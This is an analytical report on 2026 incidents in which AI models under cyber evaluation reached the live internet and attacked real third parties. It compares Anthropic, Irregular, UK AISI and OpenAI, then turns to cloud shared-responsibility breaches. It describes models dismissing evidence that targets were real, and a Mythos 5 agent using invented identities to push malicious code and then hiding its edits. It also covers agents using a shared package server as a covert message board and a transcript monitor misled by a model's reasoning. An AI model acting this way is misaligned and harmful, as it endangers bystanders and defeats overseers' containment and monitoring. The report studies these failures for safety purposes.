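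Anthropic could still have asked for proof. It lists careful validation of "all internet access paths" among the measures, available to both sides, that could have prevented the incidents. In Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy describes blocking internet access as one of the "basic control measures". A Semafor source says Irregular has since cut off internet access for every model it tests and won't restore it until it has a new containment process. Anthropic has set requirements for its testing partners.

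Anthropic may have skipped the check because it expected Irregular to do it. That would be diffusion of responsibility in the strict sense, and it is plausible, but nobody at Anthropic has said so publicly. Anthropic also misconfigured internal tests where it had no partner to rely on, which is some evidence against this explanation, because it suggests that Anthropic might have missed this opening even if it had been working alone.

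Using a shared evaluator also meant that one fault could expose several developers at once. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all depended on Irregular's setup, so having three customers that might notice a problem gave less protection than it appeared to.

### The company that turned out to exist

Responsibility for the fictional name is easier to trace because Irregular chose it. Its usual name check missed a real domain, which Irregular attributes to a human oversight and the domain's obscurity. Developers could also have looked up the name, but nothing suggests that anyone expected them to.

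A check may also go out of date, because someone can register a matching domain after the evaluator has approved a name. Irregular now wants to repeat the check before each run.

The coincidence explains only part of the harm. It led Opus 4.7 and an OpenAI model to a real company, and may have led Meta's model to one too. It played no part in the research model's attack on machines near its target, or in the Mythos 5 case, where the model took its package name from a document inside the exercise. A better name check would still have left those two models connected to the internet.

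### Monitoring, and a broken way out

Both Anthropic and Irregular had records that could have revealed the problem, but the intrusion in January went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic says that both companies could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that real-time monitoring would have helped to expose the problem sooner. The runs were long enough for somebody to step in before they ended.

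Irregular explains that the incidents were difficult to detect because permitted attacks also set off ordinary security tools, and because the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually late in the run. Someone reading a small random sample of transcripts would probably have missed them.

That explains why it is hard to pick out a forbidden attack among permitted ones, but it is less convincing as a reason why nobody noticed the connection. If a network is meant to be sealed, any contact with the public internet is a fault, even if the model does nothing harmful with it, and a monitor can detect that contact without analysing the hacking. The monitor would have had to cover the target machines too, since some models reached the internet through them. Its operators would also have needed to know which tests were meant to be offline, because Irregular considers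 controlled internet access essential for some evaluations.

Anthropic later checked whether its existing monitors would have caught the incidents. One of them, a Claude model that reviews transcripts after the event, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. Mythos 5 had written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. The monitor flagged about half of the actions when Anthropic removed the written reasoning and showed it only the messages, the commands and their results. Anthropic says its new live monitors, which can block actions, reliably catch such behaviour.

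The January incident also involved a broken control, this time in Anthropic's own harness. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to abort, but the command failed because the harness was misconfigured. The model tried to abort seven more times, but after the first failure it also began looking for other ways to finish the task, which led it to a third party's machine.

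In a similar incident, the test environment automatically shut down the research model's target after 24 hours, while the model was still working. The model searched for the missing machine and ended up attacking machines that belonged to other people. Anthropic replayed the run with an added instruction that allowed the model to end an impossible task without penalty. In every replay, the model gave up within four turns of the target disappearing. Being allowed to stop might therefore have prevented at least this attack, even with the internet connection open.

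### Where the accounts differ

| Question | Irregular | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| How many test scenarios were involved? | One, and its customers' later disclosures concern the same underlying issue | A different scenario in each of the first three incidents, and another challenge in the fourth |
| What did the instructions say about the target? | They gave its name and its internal addresses | They set no limits on where to look for the flag |
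| Why was the internet available? | Someone made access available unintentionally | A misunderstanding between the companies and a misconfiguration |
| Was the models' behaviour notable? | No, at least in the incident involving the real domain | Yes, with biased reasoning and recklessness, most seriously in Mythos 5 |

Both accounts of the instructions may be right, because telling a model where its target is doesn't tell it that everything else is off limits. Irregular is also describing one evaluation, while Anthropic is describing all of its incidents.

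The number of scenarios is harder to reconcile. Irregular might be using "issue" to mean the open connection, while Anthropic might be counting the exercises that ran on it. But Irregular says the issue "originated from a single evaluation scenario", which doesn't easily fit a malicious package, a search through neighbouring machines and a company involved by chance because of its name. Irregular's post is undated and may have appeared before Anthropic disclosed the January incident.

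Whether the fault was in one scenario or four matters for responsibility. If it was in one, it could have been one engineer's mistake, which a closer review of that exercise might have caught. A fault in four would suggest a weakness in how Irregular built its environments or agreed their settings with customers, and reviewing the exercises one at a time might never have exposed that weakness. The configuration records for the affected tests would probably show how many scenarios had the fault, but they are not public.

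Each company also has a reason to prefer its own version. An evaluator whose business depends on running safe tests looks better if the fault was confined to one scenario, while a developer looks better if the problem was in the test environment and not in its model. Anthropic took roughly the latter position in July.

### From operational failure to misalignment

Anthropic's July report described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had been told they were offline, so they arguably had reason to treat whatever they found as part of the simulation. Anthropic was also encouraged that the research model, the most recent of the three, had stopped when it realised its target was real.

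In September, Anthropic withdrew much of this, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed from what Claude had written. It now found two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Researchers showed individual results from the run to fresh copies of the model, which judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such evidence in only 1% of its actions. The researchers also replayed the run with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model then wrote more often that its target might be real, but it went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned its original route only when it was told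 outright in a message that the machine was on the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated alternative.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise's organisers had arranged for the company to take part. In replays, it acted against the company's system 69% of the time. This fell to 23% when the system displayed a notice that access was not permitted, and to zero when a message from the operator prohibited access. The early version of Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated either, although it treated the machines it attacked as part of the exercise. The false statement about the internet therefore can't fully explain what these two models did. Neither had been told clearly what it was allowed to attack.

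The research model's decision to stop looks less reassuring than it did in July, because when Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

All of these experiments have limits. The replays started partway through runs in which the model had already behaved badly, which may have made the model more likely to continue misbehaving. AI graders classified most of the results, and Anthropic was assessing its own models. But these conclusions are less flattering to Anthropic than its earlier ones, which is some reason to trust them.

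Anthropic also identified a training decision it made alone that probably contributed to the incidents. It had trained one version of Mythos 5 on impossible tasks, rewarding it only for accepting failure. It released a version trained without these tasks, mainly because employees found that version much more usable, and now considers this a mistake.

### How much unclear ownership explains

Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended. Most of the harm would also have been avoided, even with the connection open, if the models had stopped at the first good evidence that a target was real. Most of the harm therefore depended on both failures.

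Confusion between the two companies could explain why the connection stayed open and why nobody wrote down the scope, but not why Mythos 5 dismissed the evidence it had. It also doesn't explain every failed safeguard, because it was fairly clear who was responsible for some of them. Anthropic alone was responsible for the abort command and the training, and Irregular had taken on the name check.

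Containment remains just as important after the September findings, because a sandbox that is safe only for well-behaved models is of little use for testing unfamiliar ones. If anything, the findings strengthen the case for having someone prove that the network is closed before each run.

Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This commitment is useful for future tests, but it doesn't establish who had agreed to check the connection in the past ones. METR may be able to find out, since it has an agreement with Anthropic to investigate all four incidents. The agreement covers Anthropic's transcripts and employees, but Anthropic has not said whether METR will also see Irregular's configuration records. The initial term is eight weeks, which would have ended on 4 November if it began with the September announcement, but the two can extend it. As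 of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published its findings. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published in October, is separate from the investigation and relies entirely on Anthropic's August risk report.

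## Two comparison cases: the UK AI Security Institute and OpenAI

Irregular's network was open by accident. A misunderstanding over who should seal the network can't explain two other accidents in July 2026. AISI had opened its test network on purpose, and OpenAI ran its own test in its own research environment, with no outside evaluator. These cases help to show how much diffusion of responsibility explains and what else can go wrong.

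### What AISI's agents did on the live internet

AISI ran seven models on a new cyber range and an existing one to compare the two ranges. It later found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, in nine runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
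|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The runs affected one another, so these figures don't show how each model would behave alone. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a code-sharing platform, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, in its one bad run, reused a GitHub access token that another company's agent had left in public.

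In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI has found no real-world harm, but it admits that in several cases only people's vigilance prevented it, and those people had not agreed to take part in a test.

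### The limits on internet use

AISI set some limits in its prompt. It told the agents to break into three connected simulated environments, listed the networks that were in scope and named several systems that were not. These were more limits than Anthropic had set in its four prompts in the Irregular incidents. AISI had also given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, but it didn't explain in the prompt what they could do online or tell them not to deceive people.

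AISI explains that such instructions had not previously seemed necessary for models with alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developer intends. A human contractor allowed to download software would probably understand that this didn't include permission to trick strangers into running malicious code. AISI left this limit unwritten and relied on the models to reach the same conclusion, which made their judgement one of the test's controls.

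AISI also found that, in a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat going beyond the intended scope as the only way to solve the challenge. This may have pushed it towards more extreme methods, but agents sometimes used such methods even when they had all the instructions they needed.

Writing the limits down might not have been enough. In October, AISI published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which describes experiments that placed the model in simulated copies of the original test. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other developers' models, although the problem was particularly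 prominent in Mythos 5.

A model that recognises the harm and goes ahead anyway might also ignore a written rule, but recognising harm is different from obeying a prohibition. In Anthropic's replays of one Irregular incident, a direct prohibition from the operator stopped Opus 4.7 completely. Adding a prohibition to the prompt takes almost no effort, so AISI had good reason to include one, though not to depend on it.

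### Two decisions and one risk

AISI gave the agents internet access to make the test realistic and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure what the models could do. It could defend each decision separately, and each is fairly safe if the other safeguard stays in place, but together they remove both protections. The classifiers should block many of an internet-connected agent's attempts to hack real websites, and a closed network confines an unfiltered agent's hacking to the range.

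AISI could disable the classifiers because the developers had given it that power as a trusted partner, but it opened the network on its own authority. This looks like a situation in which responsibility could easily diffuse, since each side could have assumed that the other was considering the combination of disabled classifiers and an open network.

However, AISI was in a much better position to take responsibility for the combined risk. It controlled both settings, knew how it had set them and had designed the range. A developer can let an evaluator switch off a filter without knowing what network the model will run on. The developers may have known in general terms, since internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time and AISI describes both choices as common practice in the field. But neither AISI nor the developers have said whether anyone at Anthropic or OpenAI approved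 the combination for these runs or asked about it.

Anthropic accepts that tests without the usual safeguards need proper containment, so it had a reason to ask about containment. AISI was counting on alignment training, which the developers provide. Each side may have relied on the other's barrier without anyone asking whether either barrier would hold alone. AISI's explanation of the missing instructions supports the part of this account about AISI, but there is no public evidence of what Anthropic assumed about AISI's network.

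OpenAI was in an even weaker position once the test had started. AISI found the activity on 28 July and told OpenAI about it on 3 August, the day before both organisations published their accounts. OpenAI then promised to review how it agrees the scope of outside tests and how it assesses requests to enable internet access or lower safeguards. If the same person at the developer assesses both kinds of request for each test, that person can at least see when a test combines internet access with lowered safeguards. The evaluator would still have to be responsible for containment, since it owns the network.

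### A risk judgement that went out of date

AISI explains that it had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier generations of models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". This explanation has little to do with confusion over who was in charge.

In security work, a risk acceptance is a decision to live with a known risk, usually because removing it would take too much money or effort. It becomes stale when the facts behind it change and nobody reconsiders it. In this case those facts were about the models, so AISI could face a much larger risk by running a more capable and persistent agent on the same range, even if it changed no network settings.

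Past runs without an unsanctioned action are weak evidence that a set-up is safe. The five other models completed 44 runs without one, but at the usual 95% confidence level that can't rule out a rate of nearly 7% per run for those models, assuming the runs were independent and equally risky. Those runs are even weaker evidence about a different model, such as Mythos 5, which took unsanctioned actions in 21% of its runs.

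Naming an owner doesn't solve this problem and could make it slightly worse. Once everyone knows that AISI decides about internet access, other people have less reason to question the decision. That does little harm with a routine check, but when someone has to predict what a new model might do, a second person may notice something the first has stopped thinking about.

AISI also had better controls available. It used fine-grained network controls in all its evaluations except the cyber ranges, even though those were the tests in which it asked agents to carry out attacks. Its own guidelines recommended fitting the sandbox to the test. Narrowing the ranges' internet access would have taken some work, because an agent that needs tools may well have to download them from GitHub, where the worst behaviour took place. AISI would have had to allow those downloads while preventing the agent from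 opening accounts or posting.

AISI now requires staff to justify internet access instead of allowing it by default. Previously, access stayed open unless somebody noticed that the models had changed and objected. The justification should name the model being tested, because otherwise staff could copy last year's justification into this year's test.

### Three days before the alert

The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. AISI discovered it on the morning of 28 July, when its security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

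AISI's staff responded well once they had an alert. The bystander experiments might have suggested a slower response, with each group waiting for another to act. But no alert arrived for three days, because the monitoring covered AISI's systems in general and nobody had built a monitor for this test. The agent set off the alarm only because it had used Tor to get round some of GitHub's restrictions. Over an ordinary connection, its traffic might have looked much like the downloads that AISI had permitted.

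Outside criticism of AISI's choices has been fairly mild. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Scientific American that the experiment was "good science and reasonable practice", although he thought it needed purpose-built monitoring, and AISI agrees that it did. To check whether it had missed similar behaviour before, AISI had scanned around 40,000 older transcripts by the time of its disclosure, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

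AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. On 1 October 2026, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* that it could resume most of its evaluation work. With help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and changed how staff make decisions about risk during tests.

AISI and Anthropic then published separate studies of the model's behaviour on 23 October. Findings about a model's alignment tend to shift some responsibility to its developer, who trained it, but AISI did not use them to play down its own part. AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether [models] behave as expected". By that standard, evaluators can no longer rely on a model's good judgement for containment. Järviniemi and colleagues also advise evaluators to treat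 bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure, even when the model has reasoned that its surroundings are simulated. AISI therefore accepts responsibility for containing the model, while developers remain responsible for how it behaves.

### OpenAI's test and the shared package service

During OpenAI's internal test, agents exploited previously unknown software flaws to get from their sandbox onto the internet, and then broke into Hugging Face's systems. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and some on GPT-5.6 Sol. They ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI both developed and evaluated the models, and its own staff managed the test environment.

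The sandboxes had no direct connection to the internet, but the agents sometimes needed to install software packages. OpenAI let them fetch packages through Artifactory, a program from the software company JFrog that OpenAI ran on its own systems. Artifactory had internet access so that it could download the packages. The isolation of every sandbox connected to it therefore depended on Artifactory passing on only packages.

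OpenAI also deliberately had many of its research experiments share the same Artifactory credential. Agents in separate experiments could therefore leave files in the same place, and they used the service as a message board. Outside reviewers from METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, identified 1,200 agents that sent 70,000 messages there in total (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Even if a team configured its own test correctly, its agents could still pick up stolen credentials from agents in another team's test.

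Problems also carried over from training to testing. OpenAI trained the research model while agents could use the message board and reach the internet through Artifactory. OpenAI's technical report also describes training tasks that rewarded models for exploiting their surroundings. The people who ran the July test therefore received a model that had already had the chance to learn these habits. It isn't public whether they knew this.

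JFrog had a much smaller part in containment. It was responsible for the quality of its software and could fix flaws once it knew about them. But OpenAI chose to make Artifactory part of the boundary, and only OpenAI knew what would happen if Artifactory failed. OpenAI reported one flaw to JFrog on 6 July and blocked that route itself, so it resumed its tests the next day without having to wait for JFrog. The agents then used other flaws that neither company knew about. Better communication with JFrog would not have fixed those, but OpenAI could have limited the damage by putting a second, independent barrier between Artifactory and the internet. Its new design therefore has separate network controls at two levels.

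### Who at OpenAI knew what

The signs of trouble went back almost two months, but different people saw them.

| Date | Who saw something | What they saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team at OpenAI | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | OpenAI describes no response |
| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call responders | Agents scanning the internal network and using Artifactory as a message board | They advised that the test could continue |
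| 5 July | OpenAI's incident responders | Signs that someone had taken administrator control of Artifactory | They took it offline, and OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | An intrusion into its own systems | It disclosed the intrusion publicly |
| 19 July | OpenAI's security staff | Unusual use of accounts connected to Artifactory | They began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert |
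| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face | The same stolen credentials in both investigations | OpenAI connected the intrusion to its models |

The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* summarises the first row by saying that OpenAI "knew in late May". OpenAI says more narrowly that an internal team had seen the activity, but that the message board and its significance "were not apparent" to the leaders in charge of the response on 5 July. Both descriptions can be correct. It makes little difference to a victim such as Hugging Face which OpenAI employees knew, but to prevent another accident, OpenAI has to find out where the information stopped being passed on.

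News of the message board may have failed to reach the leaders twice. The responders on 27 June had also discovered the board, eight days before the leaders handled an incident on the same service without knowing the board existed. OpenAI has not explained why neither discovery reached them.

The leaders' lack of information affected the repair. OpenAI removed the shared credential, blocked the flaw it had found and restricted the requests that agents could send to Artifactory. Rebuilding the service also happened to erase the message board. These repairs were reasonable for a compromised server but less suitable for a group of agents that had spent weeks looking for ways out and sharing what they found. By 8 July, about a day after the tests resumed, agents were on the internet again and had built a new message board.

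In terms of the five relations to a control, the leaders were answerable for the response but weren't informed of the state of the boundary. This kind of mismatch can arise between teams in one company as well as between companies, even though colleagues need no contract or permission to share a log.

Diffusion of responsibility fits the sighting in May fairly well. A research team that notices something odd may assume that security staff already know, while security staff may expect researchers to report anything serious. This is a guess, because OpenAI hasn't published the reasoning of the people involved. Diffusion fits the decision on 27 June less well, because the responders investigated the problem themselves, understood much of it and concluded that the test could continue. They made an error of judgement similar to AISI's, since both organisations underestimated what the agents might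 do next.

OpenAI published two accounts on 26 August that differ slightly on how serious the lapse was. Its technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that they "should have". Only the second wording admits a failure to act. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) was blunter, reporting that the company had "missed and failed to act on" several signs.

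The public information about who saw the early signs comes from OpenAI, and there is little outside evidence. At OpenAI's request, METR and Redwood examined the models' behaviour from 7 to 13 July. Their review did not cover the events of May and June or OpenAI's response later in July.

OpenAI also had a better monitoring system that it didn't use for the tests in this incident. The system checked a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and it covered many of OpenAI's largest training runs and most of its internal coding work. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably somewhat generous, because OpenAI improved the system after studying this incident. Even so, extending the system to these tests was entirely within OpenAI's power.

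### Hugging Face found the intrusion first

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, which didn't yet know that the intruder was its own group of agents, contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI found the answer by investigating an alert about its own internal systems. On 19 July, a security tool noticed unusual activity from agents that were attacking those systems. Staff then found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. They contacted Hugging Face on 20 July and learned that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

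Hugging Face and OpenAI each had evidence that the other needed. Hugging Face could see a break-in but not the test that had caused it, and the Python registry had been in the same position with Mythos 5's package. OpenAI had records of the agents' activity but had not connected them with an intrusion elsewhere. If the agents had stopped after 13 July, OpenAI would not have received the alert of 19 July and might have taken much longer to make the connection, though Hugging Face might still have traced the server name.

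### Who can stop a test, and who can restart it

Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that the summer's incidents had different causes but shared one failure. "You just don't test without monitoring," he told Scientific American. His criticism fits AISI's case well but OpenAI's only in part. At OpenAI, a monitoring tool had raised an alert two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face, and the staff who investigated it let the test continue. A better monitor would have given them more information, but someone would still have had to decide to stop the test.

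OpenAI now plans to specify which teams must respond to such incidents, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts from the programs that read models' reasoning, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, by contrast, the test continued even though the responders knew of a real problem. The rule might not have applied that day, however, because the alert came from an ordinary security tool.

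The power to restart a test may be just as important. By 7 July, OpenAI's tests had been stopped, the service had been rebuilt, and two groups of employees had seen the message board. Whoever approved the restart needed to hear from both groups first, and a job title alone would not have ensured that. AISI faced a similar decision whenever it put a new model on an old range, although it may not have seen this as a decision. An owner in either position needs set points for reviewing the test, such as the arrival of a new model or the end of an incident, and the authority to keep the test closed until the people who have seen something unusual have reported it.

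## Shared responsibility in cloud computing

AISI and OpenAI each controlled most of the boundary around their own tests, but an organisation that rents its machines has to rely on the host for part of it. Cloud companies were dividing security duties with their customers long before anyone tested AI models on rented machines, and they publish the division as a shared-responsibility model. Shared-responsibility models have existed long enough to be compared with real breaches.

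The *Shared Responsibility Model* of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, is one of the best-known models of its kind. It makes AWS responsible for security "of" the cloud and the customer responsible for security "in" the cloud. AWS protects the buildings, the hardware, the network and the software that divides one physical computer into many virtual ones. The customer protects what it puts in the cloud, including its data, applications and users' accounts.

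### How the duties move

The division of responsibility depends on what the customer rents. With an infrastructure service, the customer gets a virtual machine and runs everything on it. With a platform service, the provider also runs the operating system, and the customer adds its own code or data. With a software service, the provider runs a finished application that the customer uses over the internet.

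On EC2, Amazon's virtual machine service, the customer has to update the operating system and configure the firewall. On S3, Amazon's storage service, AWS does both, and the customer mainly decides how to encrypt its data and who may read it. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Breach Debrief*, the provider of a finished application usually secures the application, while customers manage their own settings and user access. Customers therefore keep control of access on all three kinds of service.

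AWS's *Shared responsibility*, a longer version for engineers, also sorts controls by who does the work. Customers *inherit* the controls that AWS handles entirely, such as the locks on a data centre. Controls that the customer handles entirely, such as keeping certain data inside a particular security zone, are *customer specific*.

AWS calls the remaining controls *shared*, meaning that each party applies the same kind of control to its own part of the system. In its main example, AWS patches its infrastructure and the customer patches its own operating system. Each patching task has one owner, which avoids an overlap.

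Some managed databases, however, split the job of patching between the provider and the customer. On Amazon RDS, where each customer has a separate system, AWS finds the flaw, prepares the patch and notifies the customer, who then applies it or schedules a restart. This lets customers avoid a restart at a bad moment, but a customer that ignores the notice can leave the flaw open even though AWS has done everything it promised. On S3, where many customers use one system, AWS applies the patch without waiting for them.

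AWS says that responsibility for verifying controls is also shared. Customers can consult its compliance documents, which include reports by outside auditors, but they can't enter its data centres to test the physical security themselves.

### One outbound rule on three kinds of service

To stop software it runs in the cloud from contacting the internet, a company needs a firewall rule that blocks outbound traffic. The cloud service it uses determines who can set that rule and who can check it.

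| Service | Who sets the outbound rule | How the customer can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure (a virtual machine) | Customer | Read the rule, and try to reach a website from the machine |
| Platform (the customer's code on the provider's system) | Provider, except for any settings it offers to customers | Have the code try to reach a website |
| Software (a finished application) | Provider | Usually only by asking the provider or reading an auditor's report |

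On a virtual machine, the customer can be the control owner in the full sense, because it can both change the firewall rule and test it. The customer must also take the initiative, because a new EC2 firewall, which AWS calls a security group, allows all outbound traffic until somebody restricts it. If the customer leaves that default in place, AWS has still met its own responsibilities.

Platform services vary more. Some let customers send outbound traffic through a private network with its own rules, and others don't. A customer can still test outbound connections from its code, although one failed connection doesn't prove that every route is closed. On a software service, the customer may be able to switch off features that send data elsewhere, but it can't see the provider's firewall.

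An evaluator that builds its sandbox on rented virtual machines is an infrastructure customer, so it is responsible for sealing the sandbox. If it uses a ready-made sandbox service instead, the provider takes on some of that responsibility, and the evaluator needs to find out how much. AWS divides duties only between itself and its customer. It leaves the customer to agree on responsibilities with anyone else involved, such as the developer whose model is being tested.

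### Capital One: a customer's error and a provider's default

In 2019 a hacker stole personal information about roughly 106 million people in the United States and Canada from Capital One, a bank that kept its data on AWS. The bank had misconfigured the firewall protecting one of its web applications. According to Krebs on Security (2019), the hacker made this firewall contact AWS's internal metadata service, which supplies a machine with temporary credentials. The bank had also given the firewall far too many permissions, so the hacker could use its credentials to list and read the files in any of the bank's data stores.

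Under AWS's model, the customer was responsible for both errors. AWS's security chief, Stephen Schmidt, wrote to Senator Ron Wyden in August 2019, blaming the bank's firewall and permissions that were "likely broader than intended". CyberScoop's *Amazon Web Services finds no ‘significant issues’ at other companies* quotes the letter.

The bank's regulator, the OCC (2020), also held it responsible, fining Capital One $80 million for moving to the public cloud without first setting up effective ways to assess the risks, and for being slow to correct the problems. Fox Rothschild's *Capital One Fined $80M for Shoddy Public Cloud Security* (2020) notes that the failings included the design of some network security controls. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *OCC Imposes $80 Million Penalty in Connection With Bank Data Breach* (2020), this was the OCC's first significant penalty against a bank over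 a data breach. The OCC's findings describe ordinary negligence by the organisation responsible for the controls more than confusion over who was responsible.

But the bank's errors would probably have done much less damage if the metadata service had been harder to exploit. Wyden and Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Amazon, arguing that it "shares some responsibility" for the theft (Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden and Warren to FTC*). Their main evidence, according to the trade publication CIO Dive, was that Google and Microsoft had built in mandatory protection against this kind of attack and AWS had not, although someone had warned AWS by email in August 2018. AWS replied that the weakness was "not the primary factor" (CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On ‘Defective’ AWS Cloud Services*).

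AWS can be right about that and still have been able to prevent most of the harm. The OCC's fine doesn't settle the matter, because the OCC was judging the bank, not its supplier. The Federal Trade Commission does not appear to have brought a case.

In November 2019, AWS introduced a second version of the metadata service that requires a machine to open a session before it can obtain credentials. A technical post on dotat.at describes this as a direct response to the breach. But AWS offered the new version alongside the old one, so customers who took no action were no safer. AWS later announced that from mid-2024 its newly released types of machine would use only the new version by default, though customers can still turn the old one back on.

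### Snowflake: an optional second login step

From April 2024, criminals used stolen passwords to enter companies' accounts on Snowflake, a cloud data platform. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Snowflake and the security company Mandiant notified roughly 165 customers that might have been exposed. Malware on computers that did not belong to Snowflake had collected most of the passwords, some as early as November 2020.

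Mandiant found that the stolen passwords still worked and that the affected customers had not limited logins to trusted locations. Their accounts also did not require multi-factor authentication (MFA), which asks for a second proof of identity after the password. SecurityWeek reports that Mandiant traced every incident it handled to a customer's credentials and found no evidence that the thefts had begun with a breach of Snowflake's own corporate systems.

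Jungco (2026), in *Snowflake Hacker Pleads Guilty in 100M-Person Breach*, puts the number of people affected by the Snowflake breach at 100 million or more. But plaintiffs allege that the thieves took information about over 500 million people, according to the US District Court for the District of Montana's *Order Regarding Initial Case Management Conference* (2024).

Under the usual model, customers were responsible for fixing all three weaknesses. MFA is well known, so it is fair to blame companies that held data on millions of people and didn't use MFA to protect it. But only Snowflake could change the rules for every customer, and it was slow to do so.

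| Date | Change at Snowflake |
|---|---|
| June 2024 | Says it is "developing a plan to require" MFA |
| October 2024 | Turns MFA on by default for password logins in new accounts |
| Late 2024 | Promises to block password-only logins by November 2025 |
| October 2025 | Moves the end of a revised timetable from August to October 2026 |
| August to October 2026 | Enforces MFA for people who use passwords, and bans passwords for automated users |

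The first entry comes from CyberScoop's *As many as 165 companies potentially exposed in Snowflake-related attacks*. Snowflake itself made the November 2025 promise. Its *Planning for the deprecation of single-factor password sign-ins* gives the later dates and explains that customers had found the earlier milestones too complex.

Snowflake's customers had some reason to want more time to replace password-only logins. Automated users can't type in a code from a phone, so engineers had to set up another login method for them. Keboola, whose product runs on Snowflake, warned in its notice *Action Required* that older set-ups would stop working when the last phase of the change began on 7 September 2026. Snowflake exempted trial accounts and "reader" accounts, so some accounts may still rely on a password alone. Snowflake's *The New Strong Authentication Hub* (2026) describes a feature for customers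 who need an extension.

So far, the known payments have come from Snowflake's customers. The car-parts retailer Advance Auto Parts agreed to pay $10 million and the department-store group Neiman Marcus $3.5 million to settle claims over the thefts (Bloomberg Law's *Advance Auto, Neiman Marcus Settle Snowflake Data Breach Suits* (2025)). But despite the division of duties, a federal judge refused to dismiss negligence and other claims against Snowflake, Ticketmaster and LendingTree (Grande's *Snowflake, Clients Can't Escape MDL Over Cloud Data Breach* (2025)).

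That ruling doesn't mean any of them was at fault. An appeals court has since decided that LendingTree can't force its users into private arbitration (Law360's *9th Circ. Says Lending Co. Can't Arbitrate In Snowflake MDL*).

### Exchange Online: the logs that cost extra

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China read email stored in Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an official US investigation, counted 22 affected organisations and 503 individual accounts. The victims included the US Commerce Secretary, and the hackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

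The hackers had a stolen Microsoft signing key, which let them forge the tokens that prove a user has logged in. Microsoft was responsible for guarding that key, and customers inherited the protection. Microsoft created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. But it replaced such keys by hand, and it stopped doing so in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage. It had no alarm to warn staff that a key was too old. A separate flaw let a key meant for consumer accounts open business accounts as well.

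Microsoft was clearly responsible for these controls. The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. The clear division of duties did not help customers, because they had no way of knowing that Microsoft was neglecting its part.

The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. Its security staff had written an alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that used a log of access to mailboxes. Only customers with a premium licence, which the department had paid for, could see this log. British victims didn't have the log, which made it harder for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to verify what Microsoft said about the hackers' earlier activity. Customers were supposed to protect their own data, but many lacked the information they needed to detect a theft.

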